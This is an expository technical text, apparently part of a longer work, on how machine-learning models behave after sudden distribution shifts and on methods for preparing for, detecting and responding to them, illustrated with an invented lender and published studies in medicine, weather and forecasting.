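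Some models came through the pandemic without measurable harm. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a study with authors from the health-software company Dedalus HealthCare, followed six of the team's own models for predicting sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals until 2021. Their AUROCs did not change significantly and alerts did not surge, although a sepsis model elsewhere more than doubled its alert rate and its hospital shut it down. The predicted probabilities for sepsis and delirium drifted from the observed frequencies. The team also calculated net benefit, which adds credit for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones, weighted according to the threshold. It did not change significantly at the thresholds of interest. This is a real-world counterpart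 to the label shift in the table, where the predictions were off but the decisions held.

### Weather records and pretrained forecasters

The largest recent tests of learned models outside the range of past data come from weather forecasting. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines every case in 2020 when temperature or wind at a place on land broke the local record for that calendar month since 1979. There were 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. The paper compares three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

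Across all weather, the learned models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES was better for record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The learned models underestimated hot records, and the error grew the further the temperature exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Two later studies dispute this conclusion. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, point out that the three models were trained to minimise squared error, which makes them predict the average of the possible outcomes. HRES computes one possible outcome, which may well be extreme. Suppose certain conditions lead to 36 °C half the time and 40 °C the other half. The best forecast by squared error is then 38 °C, but anyone who checks only the days that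 reached 40 °C will find it two degrees too low.

A fairer test uses *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that together give a probability for each outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on the heat of 2022. Between 39% and 45% of the observed heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for one learned ensemble, WeatherNext 2, and 11–21% for the other. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, but it still did worse than the learned ensembles on scores that also penalise false alarms.

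*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four learned ensembles further past the old records. For two-day heat forecasts, their scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's at the record and 55–62% better at two local standard deviations beyond it. The latter figures rest on only 28 observations, some of which may come from the same heatwave. Much of the gain came from giving less probability to records that did not happen, which accounted for about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement at the record.

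On the 28 extreme observations alone, WeatherNext 2 did 17.9% worse than the physics-based ensemble. This comparison favours the ensemble because it forecast such extremes about eight times as often as they occurred. Results for wind were mixed, and some rankings reversed when the team checked the forecasts against a different reconstruction of the weather. These tests contradict the claim that learned models generally fail beyond past records. It is still unclear how well they forecast the very worst events, although *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found some evidence in their favour. It evaluated 178 tropical cyclones, and the two learned models in operational use had a larger relative advantage over the physics-based ensemble near cyclones than over the globe as a whole.

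Weather is also a favourable case because a temperature that is new in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in a global model's training data, as Van Velthoven and colleagues note, and the laws governing the atmosphere do not change when a record is broken. A record temperature is therefore closer to a covariate shift with some relevant past data than to a concept shift, but the same cannot be assumed for laid-off borrowers.

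Economic and business forecasters have high hopes for *foundation models*, which developers train on a huge collection of time series and then apply to new ones without further fitting. The models' parameters come from the pretraining data. *CLOUDADV* (2026), which uses these models to choose the size of rented computers, argues that their parameters can't become outdated because none are fitted to the customer's series. But *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) finds that accuracy depends heavily on how closely the new series resembles the pretraining data. *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites one study in which these models failed on cloud-computing workloads, and another in which traffic-speed forecasts were off by 3 mph on average but by about 11 mph when traffic conditions changed.

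*Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, 2025) reports that three foundation models forecasting national economic data lost accuracy during rapid shocks but recovered faster than classical models. Recovery speed may be the better measure. *Position* (2026) proposes *time-to-recovery*, the number of data points a model needs after a break before its error returns to the old level. But tests on past crises can make a pretrained model look better than it is. *Severe but Harmless* notes that public pretraining collections contain exact copies of standard test series, so a model may have been trained on the crisis it is supposed to forecast.

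There is less evidence on foundation models for tables of separate cases, such as loan or hospital records. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tests these models on three datasets with shifts in outcome frequency, social background and region, but none of these shifts is an abrupt change over time.

### Preparing a model before the shift

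*Importance weighting*, which Leest and colleagues used to estimate a model's performance, can also help developers fit a model. Each old case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

the frequency of its inputs in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. The developers then fit the model by minimising the weighted average loss. If p(y|x) has not changed, the weighted average over old cases equals the ordinary average over new ones, so the model is fitted to the new population without any new outcomes. After the advertising campaign, each salaried record would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each self-employed one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

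In that example the weights would change nothing, because the model already predicts the right risk for both groups. Weighting helps when a formula is too simple to fit every group well, because it makes the formula fit the groups that are now common more closely.

The method needs old cases of every kind that appears among the new ones. If the campaign attracted students and the lender had never lent to a student, p(x) would be zero for them and there would be no record to reweight. Having only a few old cases is nearly as bad. Suppose students were 10 of 1,000 old borrowers and are now half of the applicants. Each student's record gets a weight of 50, so ten people carry half the total weight, and the weighted sample is about as informative as 40 ordinary cases. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) describes a guarantee for regions with little or no overlap, but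 it assumes that the model's error there is small, which the lender doesn't know. After the layoffs, the mix of applicants is the same, so every weight would be 1 and reweighting would return the old model.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* prepares for a range of possible futures. The developers specify a set U of distributions the model might meet and choose the model whose worst result over the set is best:

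min over f of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

The robust rule depends on the choice of U. If the lender allows for a default rate of up to 9% among salaried applicants, approving them is still the best policy in the worst case, so the lender keeps its current rule. If it allows for up to 14%, approving them loses 0.40 per loan in the worst case while refusing everyone loses nothing, so the robust rule is to stop lending.

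That protection is expensive. Under the ordinary rule, the lender loses 320 a month after the layoffs, or 4,800 over the fifteen months before a corrected model is ready. The robust rule avoids this loss but reduces profit by 480 in every ordinary month. If layoffs like these come once in ten years, the lender gives up 50,400 over the other 105 months to avoid losing 4,800. A hospital might accept a similar trade-off to avoid deaths, but a lender that did so would soon go out of business.

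Guo and colleagues tested a version called GroupDRO, which gives more weight in training to whichever group of past years has the largest error. They also tested several methods that look for patterns common to all periods, some of which also used unlabelled records from 2017–2019. None was reliably better than ordinary training on the same records from 2008–2016. Newer data helped more. Ordinary training on records through 2016 instead of 2010 raised the AUROC by as much as 0.049, and models trained on 2017–2019 records did better still on some tasks, by up to 0.071. Differences among past years can prepare a model only for similar differences in the future, and a shock may bring changes of another kind.

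### Refitting on recent cases

Since newer data help, an organisation can refit the model on a short window of recent data, as Instacart did when it cut its training data to at most ten days. Shortening the window reduces the bias that comes from mixing old and new conditions, but it also leaves fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect on the estimate.

If the lender refits the model on the latest twelve months of loans with known outcomes, the estimated risk for salaried borrowers is a weighted average of 4% from before the layoffs and 14% from after. The estimate passes 10% only when eight of the twelve months come from after the layoffs. Because outcomes take twelve months to become known, this happens twenty months after the layoffs. With a one-month window, it would happen after thirteen months.

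The same window would be too short for a smaller lender. If it made only 20 salaried loans a month and the true default rate were still 4%, two or more of those loans would default in about 19% of months. In those months, the estimated default rate would be 10% or higher, and the lender would wrongly refuse every salaried applicant.

Ben-David and colleagues examine a compromise that keeps the old records but gives them less influence. The developers minimise

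α × (error on new cases) + (1 − α) × (error on old cases).

For any rule, this weighted error differs from the true error under the new conditions by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). A larger α reduces that bias but makes the result depend more on a small new sample. The best α depends on the sizes of the two samples and on how different the old and new conditions are. After the layoffs, d is zero and λ is unknown, so a lender that compared only the applications would treat old and new loans as equally relevant.

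Training only on recent data also cannot help until those data include the shock. Kagerbauer and colleagues trained 272 models on only the last six months of 2019, and these lost accuracy in the first wave as well. Most already had a worse AUPR before the pandemic, presumably because they were trained on 11,161 cases instead of 102,666. Giving older data gradually less weight did not prevent the loss, and neither did rescaling the numerical inputs to a common mean and spread. Once the recent data include the shock, refitting risks adapting the model to a temporary condition as if it were permanent, as with the lender whose corrected model arrives after the layoffs have ended.

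### Adjusting the margin of error

Another approach widens the margin around a model's predictions when it starts to fail, without changing the model. *Conformal prediction* uses past errors to turn a forecast into an interval. If 90% of a model's recent errors were smaller than 5 units, the next interval is the forecast plus or minus 5. The interval contains the outcome about 90% of the time if the new case is like the past ones, but after a sudden shift it isn't.

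*Adaptive conformal inference*, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, corrects the interval after every outcome. Let α be the intended miss rate, say 10%, and let α_t be the rate the method uses to set the interval at step t. The update is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and γ is the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers α_t and widens the next interval, while a hit raises it slightly.

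Electricity demand suits this method because actual demand is known almost at once. A grid operator might forecast each day's demand with α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05. If a lockdown then closes offices and factories, demand drops far below the forecast. Each miss lowers α_t by 0.045, so three misses in a row take it from 0.10 to 0.055, then 0.010, then −0.035. When α_t is negative, the interval must cover every possible level of demand so that it can never miss. An interval that wide gives the operator a clear warning but doesn't help it decide how many power stations to run, which requires a better forecast.

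The method's guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with a shock. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

(average miss rate) − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

Since α_t always stays between −γ and 1 + γ, the right-hand side shrinks as T grows. With the grid operator's numbers, the average miss rate can exceed 10% by at most 3/T, so it can reach 20% (six misses) over the first 30 days, but at most about 11% over a year. A larger γ tightens the limit but makes the intervals fluctuate more in ordinary times.

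The guarantee also requires every outcome to arrive before the next adjustment. The grid operator learns of its first miss within a day, but the lender would wait twelve months to find out whether the first loan after the layoffs had gone bad, and the margin would not change until then. The lender would never observe err_t for applicants it refused.

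## Detecting a sudden shift from the data

A lender that cannot prepare its model for a shock can still try to detect one quickly. It could raise an alarm whenever the latest month's default rate passes a fixed limit. Factories long used a similar method, the Shewhart chart, which judges each measurement by itself. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, point out that ignoring earlier measurements can make such a chart very slow to detect small changes. In 1954 E. S. Page proposed CUSUM (for "cumulative sum"), which adds up the evidence across measurements and is still the standard starting point.

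### CUSUM, loan by loan

Suppose the lender tracks the outcomes of its approved loans, which all go to salaried borrowers, and wants to know as soon as possible if the default rate has jumped from 4% to 14%, as it did after the layoffs. A default is 3.5 times as likely at the new rate as at the old one. A repayment is slightly less likely, by a factor of 0.86/0.96. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into scores that the lender can add up:

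default: ln(0.14/0.04) = +1.25

repayment: ln(0.86/0.96) = −0.11

The running total W starts at zero and never falls below it:

W_new = max(0, W_old + score).

The alarm sounds when W reaches ln(10,000) = 9.21.

If W is zero, a repayment leaves it there. A default raises it to 1.25, five repayments then lower it to 0.70, and another default raises it to 1.95. Between eleven and twelve repayments cancel one default. There are 24 repayments for every default at the old rate, so W keeps returning to zero, but only about six at the new rate, so W climbs.

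The floor at zero keeps good years from delaying the alarm. Without it, the total would fall by about 0.055 per loan in ordinary times and reach about −555 after 10,000 loans. After the layoffs, the lender would need almost 7,000 more loans to bring the total back to zero.

W reaches the threshold of 9.21 when some run of recent outcomes is 10,000 times as probable at a 14% default rate as at 4%. If nothing has changed, the chance that a run starting at any given loan ever reaches that ratio is at most 1 in 10,000. CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every loan, and a 1971 theorem by the statistician Gary Lorden guarantees that such a procedure goes at least 10,000 loans, on average, before a false alarm. With these default rates the actual average is above 100,000 loans, so a lender willing to accept one false alarm per 10,000 loans could lower the threshold and get its warning somewhat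 sooner.

### How long the alarm takes

After the layoffs, the average loan adds

D = 0.14 × 1.253 − 0.86 × 0.110 ≈ 0.081

to the total. This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the new and old distributions of outcomes, a measure of how much evidence of the change each new case provides. At 0.081 per loan, W needs about 114 loans to reach 9.21. A typical sequence would be 16 defaults and 98 repayments. The delay varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly 60 loans.

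The general law is

average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D,

where γ is the average number of cases between false alarms. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the law to finding the point where a language model's text starts to contain invented claims, explains it in terms of a budget: a detector must collect ln(γ) units of evidence before it stops, and each case supplies D units on average. Its measurements supply an estimated 3.5 units per token (a word or part of a word), over 40 times what the lender gets from a loan. The best possible detector would therefore need only a token or two.

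*Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that no method has the shortest delay for every possible date of the change. Lorden therefore compared methods by their worst-case average delay. By that standard, when false alarms are rare, no method with the same γ can have a shorter delay than the law gives, and Veeravalli and Banerjee recount that later work proved CUSUM exactly optimal. The proof assumes independent cases and known distributions before and after the change. Layoffs can violate the independence assumption, since borrowers who worked for the same employer may default together.

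The delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them ten times rarer adds ln(10)/0.081, or fewer than 30 loans. The size of the shift matters much more. If the default rate rose only from 4% to 6%, D would be 0.0045, and even a CUSUM designed for that change would need about 2,000 loans to detect it. One designed for a rise to 14% would need several thousand on average. Its total tends to rise only when the default rate is above about 8.1%, so at 6% it would reach the threshold only through a chance run of defaults.

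### What label delay adds

The calculation so far counts outcomes, but the lender has to wait for them. Suppose it makes 20 short-term loans a day and learns the outcome of each after 90 days, instead of the twelve months in the earlier examples. For the first 90 days after the layoffs, every outcome that arrives is from a loan made before them. Outcomes from the newer loans then arrive at 20 a day, so 114 of them take just under six days. The alarm sounds on about day 96, by which time the lender has made about 1,900 more loans at an average loss of 0.40 each, about 770 in total.

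With the original twelve-month delay and 800 loans a month, the alarm would come after just over a year and about 9,700 loans. A better statistical method could save at most a few days in either case. In practice, layoffs would also hit existing borrowers, so some warning might come earlier than in this simple model. The lender could also track an early sign such as a missed first instalment, provided that this still predicted default after the shift.

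### Tests that need no outcomes

Applications arrive long before repayments, so a shift in them can be detected sooner. A *two-sample test* checks whether chance could explain the difference between old inputs and new ones. The lender has only one input, so it can compare the old and new shares of salaried applicants. It could also run CUSUM on the applications. After the advertising campaign that brought the salaried share from 80% down to 50%, D is 0.22 and the alarm would take about 41 applications, little more than a day's worth.

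With many inputs, a direct comparison needs far more cases. One solution is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If it does better than guessing on cases it wasn't trained on, the two samples differ. Another is the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which scores how similar pairs of cases are. If old and new cases are on average less alike than cases from the same sample, the distribution has probably changed.

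*Black-box* tests compare the model's outputs instead of its inputs, so they don't require knowing how the model works. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, report that an earlier test of this kind reliably detected artificial changes to images, such as cropping and rotation, from about 200 new cases. They also note that information is lost when the inputs are compressed into outputs, so some changes in the inputs don't show up in the outputs.

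If the lender is willing to assume a label shift, it can go further and estimate the new default rate from the applications alone. Under a label shift, self-employed people remain 42.9% of defaulters and 18.6% of repayers. If q is the new default rate, the share of self-employed applicants, all of whom the model flags as too risky, must be

0.429q + 0.186(1 − q).

When the overall default rate doubled in the earlier example, this share rose from 20% to 21.4%. Solving for q gives 11.2%, which is correct. But with 1,000 applications, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 27,000 applications, or more than two years' worth.

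The assumption can also badly mislead the lender. If a small advertising campaign raised the self-employed share to 30% and nothing else changed, the true default rate would be 6.4%, but the formula would return 47%. After the larger campaign it would return 130%, which is impossible, so the lender would at least know the assumption was wrong.

### Testing how easily another model could disagree

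Ginsberg and colleagues propose a test called the Detectron that looks for input shifts the model may not be able to handle. It trains new classifiers of the same type as the model to match its predictions on the old training data but disagree with it on as many new cases as possible. Doing both is hard when the old data firmly settle how to treat the new cases, so easy disagreement means that the old data support more than one answer.

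The lender described earlier had records covering incomes from 20,000 to 60,000. A formula in which risk keeps falling above 60,000 can fit those records as well as one in which risk starts to rise. If many new applicants earn 120,000, a second model can therefore make different predictions from the first for all of them and still fit the records equally well. For applicants who earn 40,000, its predictions can differ only a little before it fits the records worse.

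Training must put agreement on old cases ahead of disagreement on new ones. If there are m new cases, the method gives each disagreement a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all m counts for less than one extra agreement on an old case. It then trains further classifiers to disagree on the new cases where all earlier ones agreed with the model. Some disagreement is possible even without a shift, so the test repeats the procedure on old cases the model has not seen and raises an alarm only if disagreement is clearly more common on the new cases.

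According to Ginsberg and colleagues, the Detectron outperformed existing methods on images and tabular data, especially with samples as small as ten new cases. An alarm means that the old data no longer justify the model's predictions, though they could still be correct.

### Why these tests miss a pure concept shift

The layoffs change neither the applications nor the model's predictions, so a test that uses only these is as likely to raise an alarm after the layoffs as before. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 5% chance of "detecting" the layoffs, regardless of its sophistication or the number of applications the lender collects. In the delay law, D is zero, so the expected wait is unbounded.

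A label shift usually changes the inputs too, and the calculation above can measure it without labels if the lender knows that the shift is a label shift. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the case when they say that only covariate shift can be identified without labels. But a label shift may change the inputs very little. In the example where defaults doubled, D for the applications is about 0.0006, so a CUSUM would need about 16,000 applications, or sixteen months' worth, to detect the shift.

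Real shocks seldom change only the outcomes. Mass layoffs would probably also change who applies and how much they ask for. A label-free test might detect that change, but the size of the change has no fixed relation to the damage to the model's predictions. *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift* examines a model that identified emergency patients at high risk of hospital admission. The model's AUROC fell from 0.856 before the pandemic to 0.826 during it. The paper lists as a limitation that its methods could formally detect changes in the data but not concept drift.

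### Separating harmful shifts from harmless ones

Label-free tests also raise alarms over shifts that do no damage, such as the advertising campaign. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that an alarm should depend on the model's loss instead. They call a shift harmful if the average loss rises by more than a tolerance that the user sets in advance:

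R_Q(f) > R_P(f) + tolerance.

Because both average losses are unknown, the test uses cautious estimates and raises an alarm when a lower limit on the current loss exceeds an upper limit on the old loss by more than the tolerance. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 old cases, which put the upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower limit on the new error rate had to exceed the old observed rate by about 7.5 points to trigger an alarm.

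The limits have to hold however often someone checks them. An ordinary test with a 10% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the user runs it once. When Podkopaev and Ramdas repeatedly checked a standard confidence bound on growing samples, the share of simulations with at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%. They instead use *confidence sequences*, whose limits are wide enough to hold at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability.

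Human intuition was a poor guide to which shifts were harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then tested it on distorted ones. Moving and slightly deforming the digits was the only distortion that consistently did serious harm, though it looked the mildest. In a test with photographs of objects, only the thickest artificial fog consistently did serious harm.

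This approach assumes much less than CUSUM because the user doesn't need to know either distribution, but it still needs outcomes, so it has the same label delay. One version of the test, for conditions that keep changing, tracks the average loss since monitoring began, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). In a long-running system, this average responds slowly to a sudden shift. Suppose the lender has made 20 loans a day for two years at a 4% default rate when the rate jumps to 14%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the overall average passes 9% only after another two years. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe how to avoid this delay by starting a new test at every case, much as CUSUM does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives another method for detecting changes in loss, with a shorter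 expected delay for larger increases.

Some alarms about harmless shifts may be worth keeping. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* compares medical models to drugs, which companies test on a limited population before doctors prescribe them to a wider one. A change in the patient population is worth knowing about even if accuracy has held up so far, because it can show that the model is now being used on people unlike those it was tested on.

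### Testing whether the decision is still the best one

A model's loss can rise without changing which decision is best, as when the lender's defaults doubled. It can also fall while the lender misses out on profit, as when self-employed applicants became safer. In an August 2026 paper, Zheng and colleagues raise this objection to Podkopaev and Ramdas and propose a test of regret called RADAR.

The table shows how the three kinds of test would respond to the changes in the loan example. It assumes a large number of cases, a small tolerance and known outcomes for all applicants, including those the lender refuses.

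| Change | Test on inputs | Test on average error | Test on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising campaign | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| Defaults double (label shift) | Alarm, but only after many cases | Alarm | No alarm |
| Layoffs (concept shift) | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Self-employed become safer | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

RADAR is meant for organisations that haven't written down their priorities, such as a police force that weighs response times against officers' workloads. It first infers which priorities would have made the existing decision the best one under the old conditions. It then splits the new data at random into two halves. It uses the first half to find the best decision under the new conditions, given the inferred priorities, and the second half to compare that decision with the existing one. If the existing one is worse by clearly more than a set tolerance,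 the test recommends a new decision. Using separate halves avoids judging the new decision on the same data that produced it, which would make it look better than it is.

Priorities inferred from decisions are uncertain. An outsider who knew only that the lender approved applicants with a 4% risk and refused those with a 12% risk could conclude that its threshold lay between the two. If the risk for salaried applicants rose to 14%, approving them would be wrong for every threshold in that range, so the outsider could safely raise an alarm. If it rose to 8.1%, the answer would depend on the exact threshold. Zheng and colleagues require only that the inferred priorities be precise enough to determine whether the decision is still adequate.

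In the reported experiments, RADAR distinguished harmful from harmless shifts more reliably than tests that ignore decisions. The experiments covered artificial problems, a partly simulated capacity-allocation task and police-zone planning. In police planning, the relevant data are call locations, which the force has immediately. For a lender, they include defaults, so RADAR would have to wait for them, as any other test would. It would also miss the change among self-employed applicants, because the lender has no outcomes for them.

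The lender could fix that by approving a few of them at random. Twenty such loans a month would cost it about 4, compared with a monthly profit of 480. Teams in two of the seven focus groups in Leest and colleagues' 2025 study did something similar, taking no action on a small share of cases to find out what would have happened without the model. In two other groups, practitioners said that regulation or business risk prevented this.

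### A hospital study of detection and updating

Statisticians have run most of the tests so far, using simulations or standard datasets. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tried label-free detection on the records of 143,049 patients from the general medicine wards of seven Toronto hospitals, covering 2010 to August 2020. They trained a neural network on 91 inputs, such as laboratory tests and administrative details, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

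They compared several detectors on artificial shifts, made by adding noise to the data or swapping inputs. The best combination applied maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to the outputs of a model trained on the old data. They then used it to compare different groups of patients and hospitals, and ran it over a moving 14-day window to look for changes over time.

The detector found shifts between age groups and types of hospital, and after changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It found none when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of another blood test. A sudden change can disappear in an average taken over many months. The detector found no overall shift when the team compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but the moving window showed one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's initial lockdown.

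Some of the shifts were harmful. After the changes in blood testing, AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases and by more in a few other groups. The detector did not measure this harm, which the team established afterwards from the patients' outcomes.

The team also simulated using the detector to trigger refitting between March 2019 and August 2020. Refitting after an alarm worked better than refitting at fixed intervals or leaving the model alone during the pandemic. The reported AUROC gain over the unchanged model was 0.44, which is hard to accept because it would put the unchanged model at 0.56 at most, barely better than guessing. The other changes in AUROC in the main text are 0.26 or smaller. The finding that updating helped is more credible than the size of the gain. The team also tried many settings for the detector and the updates, apparently on the same simulated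 deployment, which tends to inflate the results.

A model that predicts hospital deaths within two weeks is well suited to updating, because the outcomes are known soon after the alarm. The best version refitted the model on the previous 60 days of data, a window the team chose partly to allow for delays in recording outcomes.

### Telling a fault from an ordinary change

After an alarm, someone has to find the cause. In focus groups run by Leest and colleagues, practitioners had little trouble noticing that their data had changed, but in five of the seven sessions they struggled to tell technical failures from benign changes. "Tricky thing is, they naturally go up or down," one said of the measures his team tracked. The same measure can change because of a holiday, a sales campaign or a broken data feed.

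Detailed monitoring made detection harder in some ways, because it produced many alarms over changes that had no effect on predictions. One team therefore acted only on combinations of signals, such as an input having more missing values than usual while the predictions also shifted. This gave fewer false alarms, but customers' behaviour can change without any values going missing, so such a rule is better suited to catching faults than concept shifts.

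Breaking the figures down by type of customer also helped. A national holiday affects only one country's customers, but in one incident predictions went wrong for every group at once, although in different ways. The team took this as an early sign of an internal fault, which turned out to be an outage in a system that supplied its data.

Other faults produced no clear signal. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another spent about two weeks tracing a rise in false positives to a changed setting in the software that imported its raw data. The software's version history recorded the change, but nobody had connected that history to the alarms.

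Teams often had no record of changes in the outside world. They asked analysts or other colleagues whether a campaign or a supply problem might explain an alarm, and had to ask again at the next one. Researchers have developed methods for describing in advance how known events, such as a sale or a holiday, should affect the data, but none of the participants used them.

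## When the model hands the decision to a person

The alarms described so far monitor a stream of cases. A model can also *abstain* from deciding a single doubtful case, without waiting for an alarm. A simpler rule may then take over, as when a shop's website falls back on showing its bestsellers. In *deferral*, the model passes the case to a person. In an *override*, a person steps in whether or not the model flagged the case as doubtful. The difference between deferral and override matters after a sudden shift because deferral relies on the model's estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, and that estimate comes from the same pre-shift records as its predictions.

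### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier should decline to answer, as Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, recounts. Suppose a wrong decision costs c_error, a human review costs c_review, and the reviewer always gets the case right. If the model's decision has a probability e of being wrong, letting it stand costs e × c_error on average. A review costs c_review whatever happens, so it is the cheaper choice when

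e > c_review / c_error.

Suppose the invented lender has underwriters review doubtful approvals, while refusals remain automatic. A default costs the lender 9, and a review costs 0.72, or 8% as much. The model predicts a 4% risk of default for every salaried applicant and approves them all without review. This is sensible as long as the 4% is right, because a review would then save an average of only 0.36 in defaults (0.04 × 9), half of what it costs.

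After the layoffs, the true risk is 14%, and a review that costs 0.72 would save 1.26. With perfect reviewers, the lender would earn 0.14 per salaried applicant instead of losing 0.40. But the lender can apply the rule only to the model's estimate of the risk, which is still 4%, so it sends no one to a reviewer.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve this. Every salaried applicant has the same stated risk, so a threshold below 4% would send all 800 to the underwriters every month. In months when nothing is wrong, the reviews would cost the lender 288 of its 480 profit.

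### Learning when a person would do better

Chow's rule assumes a perfect reviewer. If the underwriters miss some defaulters, reviews are worthwhile only if the defaults they prevent would cost more than the reviews do. A hundred reviews cost 72, the same as eight defaults, so after the layoffs the underwriters would have to catch more than eight of the 14 defaulters in every hundred salaried applicants.

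*Learning to defer* takes into account the person's error rate as well as the model's. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a decision model and a *router* that sends each case to the model or a person, whichever it expects to do better. Developers train the two together, so the model can specialize in cases that people find hard, even if it gets worse at cases that people handle well. Earlier versions needed the correct answer for every past case. The paper extends the approach to records that show only the result of the action someone took, such as the lender's records, which don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

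A router fitted to old records learns how often the model was wrong in the past. The lender's router would have learned that only four in a hundred salaried applicants default, too few for even a perfect underwriter to earn back the cost of the reviews. After the layoffs, it would still send every salaried applicant to the model.

### Gates for unfamiliar inputs

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a router cannot judge kinds of cases that rarely appear in its records, so they add a gate that learns a boundary around past inputs and sends any case outside it to a person. They reason that people often adapt better to new situations, and they cite a study in which people outperformed an algorithm at pricing quotes with unusual features.

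Such a gate would send the applicant who earns 120,000, twice the highest income in the lender's records, to an underwriter. This is safer than acting on the formula's tiny risk estimate. If students, a group the lender had never lent to, became half of all applicants, the gate would send the underwriters 500 of every 1,000 applications. After the layoffs, it would send them none, because the layoffs leave the applications unchanged.

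Unfamiliarity is also a poor predictor of error. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a customer's message. Using only an input's distance from familiar inputs to predict wrong answers gave an AUROC of 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for a larger one, where 0.50 is no better than guessing. Some unfamiliar questions were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some that resembled familiar ones.

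### Predicting the model's errors after a shift

Another option is to train a second model to predict where the first will go wrong. Doku tried this with a model that predicted how users would rate films, using a public set of 100,000 ratings. Doku labelled the largest 5% of the model's errors on the training data as exceptions and trained a classifier to recognise them.

The classifier's AUROC fell from about 0.71 on the training data to 0.61–0.62 on later ratings, new users and new films, while errors as large as the old exceptions became about three times as common. Part of the fall may be due to overfitting, since Doku compared training data with shifted data, but a classifier with so few inputs has little capacity to overfit.

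The reason for the uncertainty mattered more. Doku distinguishes *structural* uncertainty, where the model has too little data about a case, from *contextual* uncertainty, where circumstances have changed in a way the inputs don't record. For new users, the problem was structural. Dropping the 25% of predictions that rested on the fewest past ratings reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars. For later ratings by known users, dropping 10% reduced the error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but dropping 25% raised it to 1.035. Users with hundreds of old ratings looked like safe cases, although their tastes might have changed since.

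Other signals worked better on the later ratings. Doku trained five models that differed only in their random seed. Dropping the 25% of predictions on which they disagreed most reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001. Dropping the cases that a model flagged as likely large errors reduced it from 1.027 to 1.016. By this measure, even a weakened error predictor was more useful than counting past ratings, although Doku treats the drop in AUROC as a clear result against predicting exceptions. Changing tastes in films are a milder test than mass layoffs, after which five copies of the lender's model would all agree on 4%.

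### What a certificate for abstention covers

Saeed and colleagues also tested *certified abstention*, which limits the error rate among the cases a model answers. The developers first give each case a risk score and set aside cases with known answers. They then try thresholds on the score, from strict to lenient. At each one, they calculate an upper confidence limit on the error rate among the cases the model would answer. They stop at the first threshold whose limit exceeds the target and use the last one that passed. If none passes, the model abstains on every case.

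A strict target requires a lot of data. Suppose the target is a 5% error rate and the developers want 90% confidence. If the model answers n test cases without a mistake, the threshold passes only if

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.10,

which requires 45 cases. A single mistake raises the requirement to 77.

The certificate then guarantees, with at least 90% probability, that the error rate among answered cases is no higher than the target. This holds only if the test cases and the new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint distribution. A sudden shift breaks this condition, and Saeed and colleagues state that no such guarantee is possible for shifts the developers haven't seen. For those shifts, the researchers could only count how often the error rate exceeded the target.

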